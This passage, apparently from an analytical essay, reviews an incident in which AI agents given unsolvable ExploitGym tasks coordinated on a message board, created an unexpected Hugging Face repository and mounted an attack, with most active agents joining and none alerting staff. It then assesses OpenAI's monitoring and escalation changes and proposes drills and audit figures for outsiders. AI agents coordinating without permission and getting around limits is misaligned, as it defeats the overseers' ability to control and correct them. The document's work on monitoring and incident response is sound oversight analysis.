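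Even a good regime would have missed part of this history. Agents wrote their first unexpected file in April and left their first message on May 12, and OpenAI's account does not indicate that anyone noticed either at the time. On May 26, agents on an unrelated task created a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack, but the repository might have alerted staff to the danger if they had seen it. The late May observation would have helped only if the team that made it had reported it. If executives did dismiss their employees' emails, an anomaly log would not have changed their minds, though a direct route to the board might have.

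The regime would also not have addressed one cause of the incident, which was that agents were given tasks they could not solve. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report that they were stuck, would have made the attack less likely even without a tripwire.

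Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One reasoned that it was "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. OpenAI does not describe any agent alerting a person. Giving agents a way to alert staff would be easy to try, but staff could not rely on it, because a large majority of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack had joined in.

### What OpenAI changed

| Part of a regime | What OpenAI has done or promised | What it has not made public |
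|---|---|---|
| Anomaly log | Monitoring of reasoning and actions in all training and tests that give tools to its stronger models | Whether minor cases stay open, and how many repeats force a review |
| Written trigger | Severity levels, still in development, for agents that try to get around limits or coordinate without permission | The thresholds |
| Named owner with a deadline | A pause if responders cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, and a promise to clarify who may stop or restart a test | Who the owners are |
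| Prepared response | Tools, still in development, to halt tests by agent or task, including when nobody answers a page | The conditions for restarting |
| Testing | Regular automated attacks on its own security controls | Any unannounced drills for staff |

Monitoring is the most substantial change and would have addressed the worst gap, the days from July 8 to July 13. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. The 30-minute rule would probably have changed the decision on June 27 if the system had rated the alert as severe, because the alert was true.

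The changes do less to address the late May observation. OpenAI promises a procedure for escalating problems that employees notice as well as those that monitors flag, which is what that team needed. But it describes much of this part of the plan as future work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the final rules may be clearer. Outsiders may learn more from the authorities than from OpenAI. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general have asked the company for more details, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

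OpenAI's automated attacks will test whether its software controls hold, but on June 27 the software raised an alert and people let the test continue. Only a drill can show whether they would do so again. A small group could put a copy of that alert in the normal queue, without telling the responders, and measure how long they take to reach the owner, decide what to do and stop a dummy test set up for the drill. One person would need the power to call off the drill if a real emergency began.

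The drill should take place at an inconvenient time. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. The last alert arrived at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco. The developer would also have to repeat the drill, because a team that fails one time in five will pass three drills in a row about half the time.

### An audit list for an outsider

A regulator, insurer or embedded evaluator could learn a good deal from five figures, none of which requires access to a model's weights.

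| Figure | A bad value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of triggers with a named owner | Anything below 100 percent | Some alarms go to a group, and each member may wait for the others |
| Time from signal to decision | Often longer than the written deadline, or rising | Staff can't reach the owner, or the owner is asking for more study to avoid deciding |
| Share of alarms closed without a written reason | More than a few percent | Staff have come to see the alarms as routine, and nobody can check their judgement later |
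| Thresholds changed during testing | Any that became looser | The developer is fitting the rule to the result |
| Date of the last unannounced drill | More than six months ago, or never | Nobody knows whether the present staff and tools can carry out the response |

Good values can also mislead, because staff can paste the same sentence as the reason for closing every alarm. The auditor should therefore read a random sample of the reasons. If 5 percent of the closed alarms had no real reason behind them, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

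The auditor should also ask which event the developer measures its response time from. OpenAI began stopping its tests about five and a half hours after the alert on July 19, but nearly eight weeks after an employee first saw an agent on the message board.
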